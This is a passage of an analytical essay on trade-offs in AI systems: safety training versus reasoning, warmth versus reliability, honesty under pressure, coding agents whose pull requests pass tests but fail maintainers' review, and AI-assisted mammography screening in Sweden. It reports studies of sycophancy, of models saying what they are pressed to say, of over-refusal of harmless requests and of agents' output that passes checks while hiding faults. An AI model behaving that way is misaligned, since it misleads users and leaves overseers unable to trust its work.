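The paper's figures make the trade-off look more avoidable. s1.1-32B lost 0.52 points of accuracy for each point drop in harmful answers with short refusals, but only 0.24 with reasoned refusals. One of the other models lost only 1 point of accuracy on a science test while its harmful answers fell by 8.6 points, a rate of 0.12. The third lost 8 points of accuracy on the same test, and its harmful answers rose by 1 point. Since that model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, it can't have been on the frontier.

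The model that lost least belongs to the same family as the larger model that wrote the reasoned refusals. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what a model would write anyway. Their explanation fits the findings on forgetting, since they trained all the models by imitation. The researchers who created the reasoned refusals had reported that training on them improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.

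Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, next selects examples of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies helped but left a small loss of general ability.

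*SAVeR²* defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance from the model's level before safety training, so a model that reasons just as well afterwards has a tax of zero. But suppose the developer could have used the same weeks of computation to raise the model's accuracy from 63 to 66 per cent. Safety training would then have left accuracy three points lower than it could have been, and the tax would not measure that loss.

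Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more directly, because a single reply either gives the dangerous instructions or withholds them. A refusal is usually shorter, so the model doesn't lack the resources to refuse. The two goals also conflict when a model mistakes a harmless request, such as how to kill a computer process, for a harmful one. Better judgement would make the model better at both in such cases. The February 2026 paper on distribution-grounded refinement mentions that a method of training on difficult examples made models better at refusing harmful questions and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

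*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth can reduce accuracy too. The training examples did not drop facts to make room for sympathy, because the instructions for making replies warmer required keeping every factual detail and about the same length. Competition for reply length, the obvious shared resource, is therefore an unlikely cause. A likelier explanation is that in ordinary human writing, warm people often agree with whoever they are comforting, and the model learned both habits together. That would be a correlation in the starting model, the bottom row of the accuracy and warmth table.

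General ability can improve several attributes at once. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capabilities and with the computation used to train them. As with the schools that had different numbers of hours, a correlation across models doesn't prove that a developer can raise one attribute in the next model without lowering another.

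Not every valued attribute improves as models become more capable. The 2025 MASK benchmark measured honesty separately from accuracy by first eliciting what a model appears to believe and then pressing it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. As with sycophancy, a shortage of resources is a poor explanation, and the models may instead have learned to go along with the pressure.

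### When checking an answer displaces other work

A deployed model's computation and the length of its replies can both be scarce. Suppose a travel assistant plans a journey with one change of trains. It has to compare the first train's arrival time with the second train's departure time. That comparison produces the plan and also shows that it works, so the same reasoning serves both speed and accuracy. Checking whether the second train runs on public holidays means opening another timetable, which displaces other work if customers are waiting, as at the help desk.

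Length works in much the same way. In a reply limited to 100 words, a 30-word warning about holidays leaves 70 for the journey. A silent check that finds nothing wrong uses none of the 100 words. A check can also save work, since discovering a holiday closure early keeps the assistant from booking a hotel near the wrong station.

Comparisons between models show both patterns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in less time, so the older one's extra time can't all have been necessary for accuracy. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations.

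By contrast, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, compared models on 50 very hard programming tasks. GPT-5.5 used as few as a quarter as many *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes, as Claude Opus 4.8, but scored 6.3 per cent against 13.4. Opus may have scored higher because it did more work, or because it is better at programming. To tell which, an experiment would have to vary the amount of checking within one model.

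People's time to check work may be scarcer than the model's time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it depends on human hours. They note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, companies have more and more reason to use work that nobody has verified, and measured output can rise while hidden faults accumulate.

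Using AI systems as checkers would relieve the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots can produce false confidence. The strength of their argument depends on how much human checking a job requires. Their paper is a theoretical model, but some figures are available for programming.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review and *merge* into the program or reject. Automated tests check whether the change works. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

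METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent couldn't see the human programmers' tests, but it passed all of them 38 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

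The four successful requests were of roughly the same quality as the rest. If the agent had neglected quality to pass, they should have been worse.

| Problem found | In the 11 that failed tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality | 64% | 50% |

Four is far too few to rule out competition, but there is no sign of it in the figures. The agent seems to have done poorly at documentation whether or not it solved the main problem.

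The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a request that had passed its tests, while the original programmers took 1.3 hours on average to do these tasks from scratch. At those rates, a maintainer with eight hours could finish 18 of the agent's passing requests or write 6 changes alone. Someone who rewarded the agent for passing tests and skipped the 26 minutes of work before merging would get a quicker result but a less readable program. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its staff made them without the original programmers.

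A larger comparison followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written requests that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate scores 50.

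On this scale, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the automated tests. Roughly half of the requests that passed would have failed review. The gap appeared in all three projects. However, the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after comments from the maintainers.

It is much less clear whether the gap narrows as models improve. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, which would mean the gap is widening, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one project, scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

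In *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the Entropic Thoughts blogger looked only at the acceptance rates and questioned whether they were rising at all. A reader replied in the forum discussion that the newest model in METR's data was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that many programmers had noticed a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

The reasons for rejection show that most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Models can therefore get better at what the tests leave out without getting worse at passing them. Wang and Huang's theory of a limited effort budget is still consistent with this if newer models have more effort available or use it better.

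FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, adds evidence from 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and the rules for grading them. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it, and otherwise earns points for quality. In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring model with publicly available weights, scored 37, 16 and 3.8 per cent.

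These scores are not comparable with METR's, because the tasks are different and maintainers chose them to be hard. They also don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark is already at version 2.0. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents.

One FrontierCode task suggests that some quality problems have little to do with effort. The agent had to write a helper that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the others directly to the same place. The program behaved correctly, but if someone later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The better version is practically the same length. Writing it required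 knowledge of what maintainers prefer, and that knowledge is nonrival.

Another requirement is that a change should leave unrelated files alone. Meeting it can even save work, because the agent has less to write and the maintainer has less to read.

Real projects show no uniform decline in quality. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents with a matched set by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Maintainers later undid 6.1 per cent of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Agents' code was also less likely to contain signs of a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. But results varied by company, and reviewers commented on GitHub Copilot's pull requests and asked for changes to them most often. People may also give agents easier work in ways the matching doesn't capture.

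Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier findings that projects merged most pull requests from Claude Code, though a person had to revise nearly half of those first, and that a merge is weak evidence of the code's later quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected requests. Technical failures accounted for 35.7 per cent and issues such as duplicates or inactivity for 31.2 per cent, while the rest had no clear reason for rejection.

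Automated tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen because programmers often write tests for one particular solution. METR found this problem in only one of 27 tasks it checked.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Radiologists' time is a shared resource in breast cancer screening. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every scan. A clinic could save time by dropping the second reading, but it would probably miss more cancers.

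*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI system sorted scans into those that needed one reading and those that needed two, and helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

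| Outcome | Standard double reading | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Detection rose without an increase in false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

Slack in the old process could explain the saved work, but it is at least as accurate to say that the AI system enlarged the feasible set. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44 per cent reduction would leave 112. If each scan still gets at least one reading, about 12 women in 100 get two. The other 88 second readings had apparently been adding very little, but radiologists had no reliable way to tell in advance which ones they could skip until the AI system supplied that information.

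Slack is a weaker explanation for the higher detection rate. Every scan used to get two readings and now gets one or two, so changing which scans get a second reading could at best keep detection where it was, unless radiologists read better when a lighter workload leaves them less tired. Most of the gain probably came from AI's help in finding suspicious areas. The trial tested both uses of AI together, so it can't separate their effects.

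The detection rate also omits cancers that appear between screenings. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers in the AI group than in the other, roughly 340 against 260. Yet only about 11 fewer women in the AI group had a cancer that appeared between screenings, and chance could explain that difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the AI method as no worse than double reading on this outcome, which was the trial's main one.

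Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found later, or possibly never. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms only does harm. Detecting such a cancer wouldn't count as a false alarm, because the cancer is real. There is some reason for optimism, because Gommers and colleagues found a higher detection rate for invasive cancers but not for those that had stayed where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

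The effect on radiologists' skill is also an open question. Catalini and colleagues expect that automating routine work will leave beginners with fewer chances to become experts. With the AI method, radiologists would do about 47,000 fewer readings in a group of this size, and some of those might have been useful practice. The effect on skill depends partly on what hospitals do with the time saved. They could train radiologists, see patients sooner or employ fewer radiologists.

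### Shared resources in each setting

| Setting | Shared resource | Observed direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to reason | The model's weights, and any limit on how far they move it | Refusals of harmful requests fell | Fair: three models, all from one base |
| Training a model to refuse | The same | Reasoning fell by 1 to 31 points | Good that it can happen, weak that it must |
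| Training a model to be warm | Probably not reply length | Reliability fell | Fair, but the cause is uncertain |
| Checking answers in use | Computation, reply length and people's time | A newer model was both faster and more accurate | Weak: no experiment varied checking alone |
| Coding agents | The agent's effort and maintainers' time | Fitness to merge trailed test results by 24 points, but code quality improved between some models | Good for the gap, weak for its trend and for competition as the cause |
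| Breast cancer screening | Radiologists' time | Detection rose, false alarms stayed level and workload fell | Strong: a large randomized trial, though in one country |
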